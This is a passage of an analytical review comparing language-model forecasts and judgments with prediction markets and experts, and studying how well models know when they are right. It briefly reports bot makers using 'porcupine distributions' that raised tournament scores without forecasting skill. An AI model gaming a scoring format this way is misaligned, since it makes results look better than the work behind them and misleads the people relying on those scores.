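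Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect few traders, so a model with web search can find public information that the price does not yet include. Later, traders respond to news faster than a model that searches once and then answers. This is plausible, and Halawi and colleagues' earlier system also did better relative to the consensus early on. But prices tend to move towards 0% or 100% as a question nears its end, so models may do better early partly because the questions are more uncertain then. *TimeSeek* reports the effects of time and uncertainty separately, so we can't tell how much forecasting early helps when the price is the same.

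News from after the markets opened may also have helped the models' early forecasts. Lee and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by using only markets that settled after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among their models. But the longest market lasted 337 days and all the markets had settled by January 2026, so the longest must have opened by the end of February 2025. A model with training data up to that summer or autumn would have had months of news that traders lacked on the opening day, which could help it even if it had not seen the outcome.

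It is unclear how many markets this affected, but half of them lasted at least 89 days. Leaked information would also help most where the price was least certain, which is where the models did best. GPT-5.2's early score was +0.125 without search and only +0.085 with it, so its advantage did not come from finding news. This is consistent with a leak but does not prove one. A test on live markets is therefore more important for the early advantage than for the uncertainty pattern, because Dominus found the uncertainty pattern on ForecastBench, where forecasters answer before the questions resolve.

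### Subjects, and what search adds

Claude beat the price in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163) but did worse than the price in science and technology (−0.154), politics (−0.379) and finance (−0.609). Kimi K2.5 also beat the price in sports, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro beat it slightly in macroeconomics. No model beat the price in politics, finance, or science and technology.

The advantages in sports and macroeconomics depended on search. Without it, Claude's score would have been −0.363 in sports and −1.408 in macroeconomics. Search improved all ten models' scores in both subjects, by an average of 0.39 in sports and 0.96 in macroeconomics. In politics, it lowered seven of the ten scores. GPT-5.2 almost matched prices on political questions without search, at −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with it. Lee and colleagues think some subjects may depend more on information that is hard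 to find through occasional searches of the public web.

Claude's performance also varied with how much it searched. It beat the price when it made four to seven searches (+0.109), but did much worse than the price after one to three (−0.811) and somewhat worse after 13 or more (−0.115). Claude decided when to stop, and it may have searched least when the answer was obvious, which is when the price is hardest to beat, so this pattern doesn't mean that a model should aim for five searches.

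Each subject had only 30 markets, so a handful of results could change its ranking. Rankings can also differ between versions of the same model. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 settled Polymarket questions, with no search and no information beyond the question. On the more recent half of the questions, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best subject, with a Brier score of 0.102, and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, at 0.229, although both answered the same 34 geopolitical questions. A rule such as "trust the model on geopolitics" would therefore have to be tested again for each new model, and 34 questions would hardly be enough to test it.

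Li and colleagues also found that sports was the worst subject for three of the four Claude models, whereas it was the best for Claude in *TimeSeek*. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Li and colleagues' models had no search, and Claude also did badly in sports without search in *TimeSeek*. Li and colleagues also compare models with a forecaster who gives the same base rate for every question, not with market prices, so a high Brier score in sports may just mean that matches are hard to predict. Evenly matched games are hard for the market to predict too, so a model could score badly on them and still do better than the market.

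One of their findings suggests avoiding the most heavily traded markets. For events after the models' training period, all four Claude models did worse on the most heavily traded questions than on the least traded. When the models could have read about the events in training, prominent events were, if anything, easier than less prominent ones. Prices should also be most accurate in heavily traded markets, so a model's advantage probably shrinks there both because the model does worse and because the consensus is better.

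The evidence conflicts most on macroeconomics, because the AI system in the *Financial Times* test only matched the market on Federal Reserve decisions. Good Judgment argues that when traders overreact to news, the forecast of a system that relies on market trackers moves with theirs. *TimeSeek* reduced that problem by withholding the market price, but neither test covers enough questions to support a general rule. No ranking of subjects has yet recurred clearly across datasets.

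### Yes-or-no questions and numbers

The form of the answer may matter as well as the subject. Metaculus also split the Spring 2026 FutureEval result by question type. The scores below are in head-to-head points, and positive scores favour the bots.

| Type of question | Questions in spring 2026 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.02 |
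| Continuous number | 21 | −23.2 | +3.47 |

On a numeric question, forecasters spread probability over a range of values and score higher the more they put on the value that occurred. A score of +3.47 means that the bots typically put about 3.5% more probability there than the Pros did. On yes-or-no questions, the bots gave the actual outcome about 2.5% less probability than the Pros did. Both differences are small and come from small samples, and Metaculus warns against giving them much weight. It did not calculate confidence intervals for the numeric questions because the scores were too far from a normal distribution.

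Some of the numeric lead may also come from how forecasters enter their answers. Bots submit an exact distribution through a programming interface, while people shape theirs on a screen. This let some bot makers put all the probability on whole numbers when a question's answer had to be one. Metaculus called the result a "porcupine distribution" and changed the format of such questions when it found them, because the trick raised scores without any forecasting skill. The programming interface also rejected the very worst numeric forecasts, so those forecasts did not lower a bot's score.

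Even so, other evidence somewhat supports the idea that models are relatively strong with numbers. On ForecastBench, AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions before they did on market questions. Dataset questions ask for probabilities, not full distributions, but answering them well takes some of the same skills, such as looking up a series and working out how much it usually moves in a month. A person can do this too, but it is tedious for hundreds of questions. The finance questions in *TimeSeek* show the limit of this advantage, because a model that handles data well can still be less accurate than a market price that traders update all day.

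### Where the consensus itself is biased

One could also start from the consensus and look for questions on which the crowd's forecasts are usually too high or too low. In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues published a study in *PNAS* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over a decade. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes its main finding, that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall but systematically too high or too low in some important areas. According to Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, crowds overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it in elections.

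Correcting such a bias improves accuracy only slightly. If events priced at 10% by the market happen 7% of the time, lowering each of those forecasts to 7% reduces the Brier score by 0.03², or 0.0009, which is a little over 1% of the market's score on those questions.

Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a calibrated price can still carry little information. A model may therefore have plenty to add, which helps to explain the early results in *TimeSeek*. An earlier version of the *PNAS* study, *The knowability of the future*, found that prices are well calibrated even early on, when information is scarce. If so, models that beat early prices probably did so by distinguishing between events that the market had given similar chances, rather than by correcting a bias. They could have done this through search or through knowledge that they should not have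 had.

Politics is the clearest case of a bias that models have failed to exploit. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on both Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so likely outcomes happen more often than their prices imply and unlikely ones less often. This only partly agrees with the *PNAS* result for elections. Both findings imply that favourites are underpriced, but long shots are overpriced if prices are too close to 50% and underpriced if crowds underestimate all election probabilities. The two studies may be measuring different things, since politics includes much more than elections.

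These biases are at least partly predictable. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* describes how much correction Kalshi prices need depending on the subject, the time left and the size of trades. Predicting each group of markets from the others still accounted for 71.5% of the variation between groups. The paper also found that large political trades on Kalshi were associated with prices even closer to 50%, but this effect was smaller and less stable on Polymarket.

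In principle, then, a forecaster could improve on market prices for political questions just by moving them away from 50%. Yet all ten models in *TimeSeek* were less accurate than those prices, with skill scores from −0.376 to −1.020. The models weren't shown the prices, so they couldn't adjust them, and their own errors were much larger than the bias in the prices, so that bias gave them no advantage.

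### Conditional questions and AI progress

Some questions are hard to classify as ones where models do better or worse than the consensus, because the consensus itself is poor. A conditional question asks whether one thing will happen if another does, such as whether inflation will exceed 4% if a new tariff takes effect. Prediction markets usually cancel all trades on such a question if the condition isn't met. When the condition is unlikely, traders have little reason to tie up money or do research, so the price may reflect very little information.

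Models can easily give conditional forecasts that contradict each other, even though conditional questions look like a chance for them to beat the consensus. If a model puts the chance of a tariff at 40% and the chance of high inflation given the tariff at 50%, it should put the chance of both at 20%. If it instead puts the chance of both at 30%, at least one of its three answers is wrong. Such errors are detectable before the outcomes are known, and Lee and colleagues cite research that uses these consistency checks to judge how reliable a model's forecasts are. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and the crowd may be no better than a model that fails the check.

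Testing whether models are better or worse than people on conditional questions also requires an unusually large test, because a forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If that happens one time in ten, a comparison that would take 250 ordinary questions would take about 2,500 conditional ones.

People have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The squared error was about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. A forecast of 30% would still have been far off, but its squared error would have been 0.49.

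Language models are liable to make the same mistake. Their training data end months before they forecast, and most of the text about AI in it describes weaker systems. Search can supply recent results, but a model may still treat them as exceptions to a slower trend. If the model and the crowd both predict too little progress, their agreement is not evidence that they are right, and a model that predicts slightly more than the crowd will beat the consensus while still being badly wrong. It is sensible to check both against how similar forecasts turned out a year earlier, although AI is moving so fast that correcting for last year's error may not be enough.

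## Where do models judge better than experts outside forecasting?

Where there is no market, researchers usually compare models with a group of experts, such as the analysts who forecast a company's earnings or the editors who decide what a journal publishes. Models have beaten experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies and at identifying which research ideas were published in leading journals. In theoretical physics, a model has given correct answers to problems where the experts' own solutions were wrong.

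Most of these studies test whether a model is more confident when it is right, but not whether it is more confident when it judges better than the experts. Two report enough about the experts' errors for a rough answer to the second question.

### Predicting research results

BrainBench, the best-known early test, comes from *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts from recent *Journal of Neuroscience* articles and wrote a second version of each with a different result, such as a brain region becoming less active instead of more. They then asked models and neuroscientists to pick the original.

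The models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. The human average rose to 66.2% when counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item. Models with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, did about as well as larger ones.

Luo and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each version, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, and treated the less improbable version as the model's choice. They used the difference in perplexity as the measure of the model's confidence, rather than having the model state it. Every model was more accurate when the difference was larger, and the neuroscientists were also more accurate when they rated their confidence higher.

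Models and neuroscientists mostly found different items hard. Item difficulty for a model and for the neuroscientists had an average correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. If human accuracy stays near 63% however confident the model is, the model's lead grows with its confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence is a good enough guide to deferral under this condition. So confidence probably did mark many of the BrainBench items on which models beat the experts. But this is inferred from an average correlation, and noise in the human scores would make that correlation look lower than it is.

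*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, and concluded that language models are general pattern learners. A large perplexity gap may therefore mean only that one result fits the patterns in earlier papers much better than the other. If so, the gap would be most misleading when a study overturns those patterns.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. But the overall correlation does not show which experiments the model predicted better than the forecasters did.

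Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the public plans of economics studies and asked how large each effect would be. On 862 effects from papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, about 39% lower than the error from always predicting the average effect in the other papers (0.035). The models also gave a range for each effect that should contain the reported value 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

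These models could tell which effects were hard to predict, but Vivalt did not compare them with human experts. Vivalt notes that a wide range can also reflect sampling error in the study, which an economist could not predict either.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compares models with human experts at predicting which of two AI research ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. A version of GPT-4.1 with extra training and a tool for finding papers was right on 64.4% of pairs about language processing, well ahead of the experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since assembled 11,488 pairs to train much smaller models on the same kind of task.

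Current models can also estimate how much an idea will help. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the outcomes, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. But its R² ranged from 0.39 to 0.94 depending on the task, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.02 to 0.81. Anyone relying on these predictions would need to know how reliable the model is on their particular task.

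Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas. That is mildly encouraging, since a model that overrated its own work would probably also overrate its chance of beating an expert. But the study didn't test how models judge their own predictions, and it had no human comparison.

### Which ideas reach the best journals?

Experiments eventually produce a result, but there is no comparable test of whether an idea was worth pursuing. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' publication decisions as a substitute in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, first released in March 2026. They sorted the journals in eight social sciences into four tiers of prestige, then had a language model reduce each article to a short pitch that left out its results, authors and journal. The task was to assign each pitch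 to the tier of the journal that had published the article.

Gong and colleagues trained small models on thousands of earlier pitches labelled by tier, then tested all the models on articles published after June 2025. For the management test, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members. That test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Judge | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
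| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 general-purpose models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Best general-purpose model | 38.8% |
| Experts' majority vote | 41.6% |
| Four specially trained models | 55.0–59.2% |

The vote covers only the 89 pitches on which the experts did not tie.

In all eight fields, the trained models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Confidence here is the probability a model gave to its chosen tier. When Gong and colleagues kept only the most confident tenth of the judgments, average accuracy across the fields rose to 94.6%, with individual fields ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. A tenth is only 20 pitches in most fields and 12 in management, so the figures for individual fields are rough.

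The experts' confidence barely predicted whether they were right. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. Its correlation with correctness was 0.056 (p = 0.273), and the correlation for familiarity with the topic was 0.013. With 384 ratings, the 95% range around 0.056 runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.16, so a weak relationship is possible. Among 174 junior researchers, who gave many more ratings, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.095, which is statistically significant but very small.

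Training on past decisions seems to be why the models did well. GPT-5.5, which did not have that training, averaged 32.4% across the eight fields and was severely overconfident.

Gong and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfect method of choosing between the experts and a pair of trained models would be. It would have been right on 69 of the 89 pitches without a tied vote (77.5%). The experts were right on 37 of those 69, and only the models were right on the other 32.

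The pair was right on 60.8% of all 120 pitches. If its accuracy was about the same on these 89, the models were right on about 54, and the experts alone were right on about 15. The experts would then have been right on about 41% of the pitches the models got right and 43% of those the models got wrong. As on BrainBench, the experts' accuracy would have depended little on whether the models were right, so the models' confidence should be a fair guide to when they have the advantage.

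Even so, identifying the pitches on which to defer to the experts would improve accuracy little. One sign of low confidence is disagreement among the four trained models. All four agreed on 51 pitches and were right on 71% of them. On 23 pitches no more than two agreed, and accuracy fell to 35%. If the experts kept their usual 41.6% accuracy on those 23, deferring to them would add one or two right answers out of 120.

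The 77.5% also includes a lot of luck. With four tiers, random guessing would be right on about nine of the 35 pitches the models missed, and no confidence signal could identify those in advance.

The scoring also favours the trained models. Gong and colleagues asked the experts to rate the quality of each idea, then marked them by the tier of the journal that published it. An editor who thought a leading journal had published a weak idea was counted as wrong, while the models had trained on 4,479 examples labelled with the journal's tier. The topic alone may sometimes have revealed the tier, since the lowest tier included journals whose main subject was a different field. The result is good evidence that models can learn a field's publishing decisions, but much weaker evidence that they judge ideas better than editors do.

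### Brain scans and confidence that depends on the answer

A common plan for medical AI is to accept the model's answer when its confidence is high enough and pass the case to a doctor otherwise. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this plan in November on 3,888 brain MRI slices, 1,206 from people treated for glioma (a type of brain tumour) and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. Eight openly available models classified each slice by whether it showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100.

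For the glioma patients, the researchers tried every possible confidence threshold after the outcomes were known. No threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted answers to 5% or less. At an error rate of 10%, Google's Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and the other seven models could keep at most 2.5%.

The main problem was that confidence depended more on which answer the model gave than on whether it was right. Across both groups, Gemma's confidence averaged 97% for "yes" answers and 90.5% for "no" answers, whether they were right or wrong. These averages hide a useful set of very confident answers. About 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers for the glioma patients were wrong, so confidence, and not just the answer, must have set apart the slices it could keep at a 10% error rate.

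Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate the two effects with a formula for the covariance between confidence and correctness:

covariance = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + within-answer terms

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, μ₁ and μ₀ are the model's average confidence in its "yes" and "no" answers, and PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. The within-answer terms are positive if the model is more confident in its right "yes" answers than in its wrong ones, and likewise for "no". Only these terms reflect any ability to tell right "yes" answers from wrong ones, or right "no" answers from wrong ones.

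In healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so PPV − NPV is −1 and the within-answer terms are zero. A model that is more confident when it says "yes" is therefore more confident when it is wrong. Gemma's correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82 in this group. In the glioma patients, 70% of the slices were abnormal and Gemma's "yes" answers were right more often than its "no" answers, so the correlation was positive. The correlation changed sign between the groups for all eight models, although it was close to zero for some.

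The two groups also differed in how the scans were made and processed, so the researchers calculated what would happen if only the share of abnormal slices changed. Gemma correctly flags 61.6% of abnormal slices and wrongly flags 29.8% of normal ones. If 700 of 1,000 slices are abnormal, it flags about 431 abnormal and 89 normal ones, so 17% of the flagged slices are normal. If only 100 are abnormal, it flags about 62 abnormal and 268 normal ones, so 81% of the flagged slices are normal. Its confidence when it flags a slice would be just as high in both cases. A hospital that tested the rule on patients with known tumours could not safely use it for screening.

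For two of the models, a rule that ignored confidence did better than one based on it. At an error rate of 20%, accepting all of Gemma's "yes" answers kept 51.9% of the glioma patients' slices, while the best confidence threshold kept 48.3%. Confidence was also of little use for flagging small tumours. Qwen3.6-27B detected the largest abnormal areas nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence was only slightly higher for the largest (96% against 95%).

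The models were fairly small, and each saw a single slice instead of a full scan. The study also did not measure how well doctors would do on the same slices, so it doesn't show when a model would have beaten them. The results do suggest that, for most of these models, stated confidence would be a poor guide to when the model beats doctors. Confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, so it could identify those cases well only if doctors' errors happened to vary with it.

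The MRI results may differ from those of BrainBench and the journal study because of how confidence was measured or how the models were trained, rather than because the subject is medicine. In BrainBench and the journal study, confidence came from the probabilities the models assigned to text, and the journal models had also trained on thousands of labelled examples. The MRI models stated their confidence as a number and had no such training for the task.

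### When the expert answer is wrong

In the studies discussed so far, an expert or an annotation decided which answers counted as right. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the expert who supplied the answer was sometimes wrong. The test consists of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a solution from a specialist who would typically need up to about a day to work it out.

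The researchers at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved correctly. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Its final score was 49 out of 50. But without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible to solve.

Errors like these are common in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have failed. In four of the six benchmarks studied, the original grading had rejected every attempt the model made on 250 questions. The physicists attributed only 12 of these failures to the model. In 95 cases, the model's answer was right but the grader did not recognise it. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference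 answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal.

The other 143 questions had faulty wording or a faulty reference answer. The model did not beat the expert on every one of these, because an ambiguous question may have no single right answer.

Scoring a model against expert answers can hide its advantage over the experts and make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Suppose experts get 10 of 100 questions wrong. A model gets 98 right, including nine of those 10, and is confident on exactly those 98. If its two wrong answers also differ from the experts', it scores 89%, and nine of its confident, correct answers are marked wrong. A model that copied every expert answer, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

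The scoring distorts the measure of confidence even more. Of the 11 answers scored as failures, nine are confident answers on which the model beat the experts, and these look like its most overconfident errors. The model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly (an AUC of 1), but the measured AUC is 0.59, close to chance. A model trained to match these scores would learn to be less confident on the questions where it does better than the experts.

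The MRI study has a milder version of this problem. Its reference labels come from outlines of abnormal tissue, but a slice with no outline may still contain a real change from treatment. A model that detects the change is marked wrong. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues therefore retested four models using only large abnormalities and normal slices well away from any outlined tissue. Still, no threshold met the 5% target, so doubtful labels alone probably don't explain the failure.

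Correcting the reference answers can introduce its own bias. If experts recheck only the questions on which the model disagrees with them, they will miss any mistake that both made, and their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. Shared mistakes are plausible in TheoPhysEval because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

Ansari and colleagues avoided this in two benchmarks by having physicists review every question, whatever the model had answered. In one, a 50-question test of condensed matter theory, they repaired 29 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading method.

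## How well do models know when they are right?

A model's confidence usually carries some information about whether its answer is right, but most models greatly overestimate how often they are right. Their predictions about themselves are little better than predictions about AI systems in general. They can also only roughly predict which questions people find hard, and they would need that information to judge where they beat a crowd.

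### Ways to measure confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase such as "somewhat high". This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be too high. Xu and colleagues note that they usually fall between 80% and 100%, citing work that includes an influential early test by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*

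Another measure of confidence uses the probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) used a variation that also works for longer answers. The model was shown a proposed answer and asked whether it was true, and the probability of "true" was taken as its confidence.

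Token probabilities are better calibrated before a model is trained as a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to compare six open models before and after this training. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 points.

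Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. This takes more compute, and a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. Xu and colleagues combined three sampled answers with stated confidence, and the result was worse calibrated than a single stated confidence on 26 of 27 question sets.

If researchers have access to a model's internal activations, they can train a probe, a small statistical model that estimates confidence from those activations. Researchers can also give the model a choice with something at stake, such as a bet that pays $1 if it is right and costs $1 if it is wrong. A model that accepts this bet should believe that its chance of being right is above 50%.

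A forecast of 55% shows how likely the model thinks an event is, but not how far 55% might be from the true chance. The model might have found strong evidence on both sides, or no evidence at all. Repeating the forecast can show how stable it is. If ten attempts range from 30% to 80%, any one of them depends heavily on luck. Even if all ten are close to 55%, the forecast may still be wrong.

### Before, during and after a task

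Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task while making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance (AUC above 0.5). Newer and more capable Claude models overestimated less and were better at predicting which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

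In a second experiment, the models chose whether to accept contracts for programming tasks. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could look back at its earlier results. There was a 50% chance that it could do any given task. Barkan and colleagues ran 512 such sequences.

Some models learned from failure. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers, the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. But the models that earned more did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and only slightly by getting better at telling which tasks they could do. Suppose a model accepts 100 contracts and succeeds at 50, so that it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and succeeds at 32, it earns $14 ($32 gained minus $18 lost) without ranking the tasks any better.

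Even after failing half the time, every model still predicted that it would succeed on more than half of the tasks. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mostly from errors in those estimates. Simple feedback about past results would therefore help many of them, but mainly by correcting their average confidence. To identify where it beats a crowd, a model has to get better at distinguishing the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong.

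In the third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and predicted their chances of success again after every action. Only four of the ten models predicted significantly better after finishing than at the first step, even though they had learned more about the task by then. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which was useful, but then slowly rose on tasks they went on to fail. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

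These models are now about a year old or older, but a later study, *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), found the same problem. After finishing its tasks, a Gemini model estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it had succeeded on only 22%. Models tended to be best calibrated when asked to look for bugs in the finished work, though they were still overconfident.

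### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A model's confidence could predict its accuracy without affecting its decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence does affect decisions. They used 1,000 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, rewritten with four possible answers each. GPT-4o first answered every question, and the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option of not answering. The lower its original confidence, the more often it chose not to answer. Confidence predicted this choice much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

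Letting GPT-4o decline questions did not make it much more accurate. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. If its answers were otherwise the same, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right.

To test whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They calculated the average difference in activations between 25 questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without any change, 66.5% with the strongest change towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest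 change towards high confidence.

The intervention clearly controlled whether Gemma answered. It is weaker evidence that the activations represent confidence itself, because the researchers had sorted the questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its answer to abstaining. A change that only made Gemma more willing to abstain might have had much the same effect.

In 11,000 trials per model, the researchers also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. A user who sets a confidence threshold may therefore get a quite different cut-off.

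In all four models tested, stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered revealed more about what the model would do than about whether it was right. The probe recovered much of both measures, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.59, about the same as token probabilities (0.62).

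### Overrating its own answers

Models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models the same answers to MMLU questions, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on the measure of confidence. Putting the answer in the user's message improved calibration.

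That improvement does not show that the change helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers presented all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence overall would have improved calibration. The bias is still a concern when comparing models with a crowd.

Xu and colleagues showed models ten questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without having them answer any. On expert-level physics questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 21.1 percentage points with this method, compared with 43.4 when it gave an answer and a confidence level together. But Llama 3's error on college biology rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points. The method seems to work partly by lowering confidence in general, which helps only where confidence is too high.

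### Paying for help that cannot pay off

Asking an expert, like deferring to a consensus, is worthwhile only if the expected gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for asking. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. A model with a 70% chance of being right would gain an average of 0.25 points by consulting an expert who is right 95% of the time, so it should ask if doing so deducts 0.1 points but not if it deducts 0.3.

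*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven open models would answer 2,291 questions themselves or ask an expert. The tests varied the expert's accuracy and the number of points deducted for asking. At the largest deduction, a model that asked scored at most −0.5 points even if the expert was right, while a model that answered for itself never scored below zero. All seven models still asked for help, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

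The models asked for help more often on questions where they were less confident, but they took little account of how good the expert was. When help was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, given the models' confidence. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. Giving so little weight to the expert's accuracy is a serious weakness in deciding when to defer to human consensus.

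The models could read the numbers but had trouble combining them. All seven almost always identified the larger of two numbers. Given an accuracy and a cost, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. When they were also given the expected scores, this rose to between 83.4% and 99.7%. The seven are mostly small models, but a wider test of 46 included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol. In 28 of the 46, the rate of asking at a guaranteed loss was clearly above 5%.

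You and colleagues then used a formula, instead of the model, to choose between each model's answer and that of a larger model acting as the expert. On 2,000 trivia questions, a formula based on the models' calibrated confidence earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than letting the models choose. But a formula that used only each model's average accuracy gained just as much (0.185 to 0.276), so confidence on each question added nothing useful beyond the model's overall accuracy.

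### Self-knowledge or general knowledge about AI?

A model might predict its own results fairly well just by knowing what AI systems usually find hard. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked for this by asking models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, about themselves and about "capable AI agents in general". They used nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

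Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about AI in general had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.28.

One of the nine tests measured how well models did in different subjects, which is closest to knowing when they are right.

| Basis for predicting a model's results by subject | Correlation with its actual results |
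|---|---|
| Its predictions about itself | 0.43 |
| Its predictions about AI in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results, averaged | 0.83 |

Averaging gives the last two rows an advantage, as it does for a human crowd. Almost all of the reliable variation on this test was also shared across models, which left little that was specific to any one model for it to predict. Still, other models' results were a better guide to where a model would fail than asking the model itself.

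Models given their own past results did not predict their behaviour better than an outside analyst with the same information. Blandfort and Pawar gave each model some of its past results and had it predict its behaviour on other parts of the tests. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the model's actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28.

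### Do models know what people find hard?

A question that is hard for a model may be even harder for people, or it may be easier. Exams are a good place to test whether models can tell which, because exam boards record how many people get each question right.

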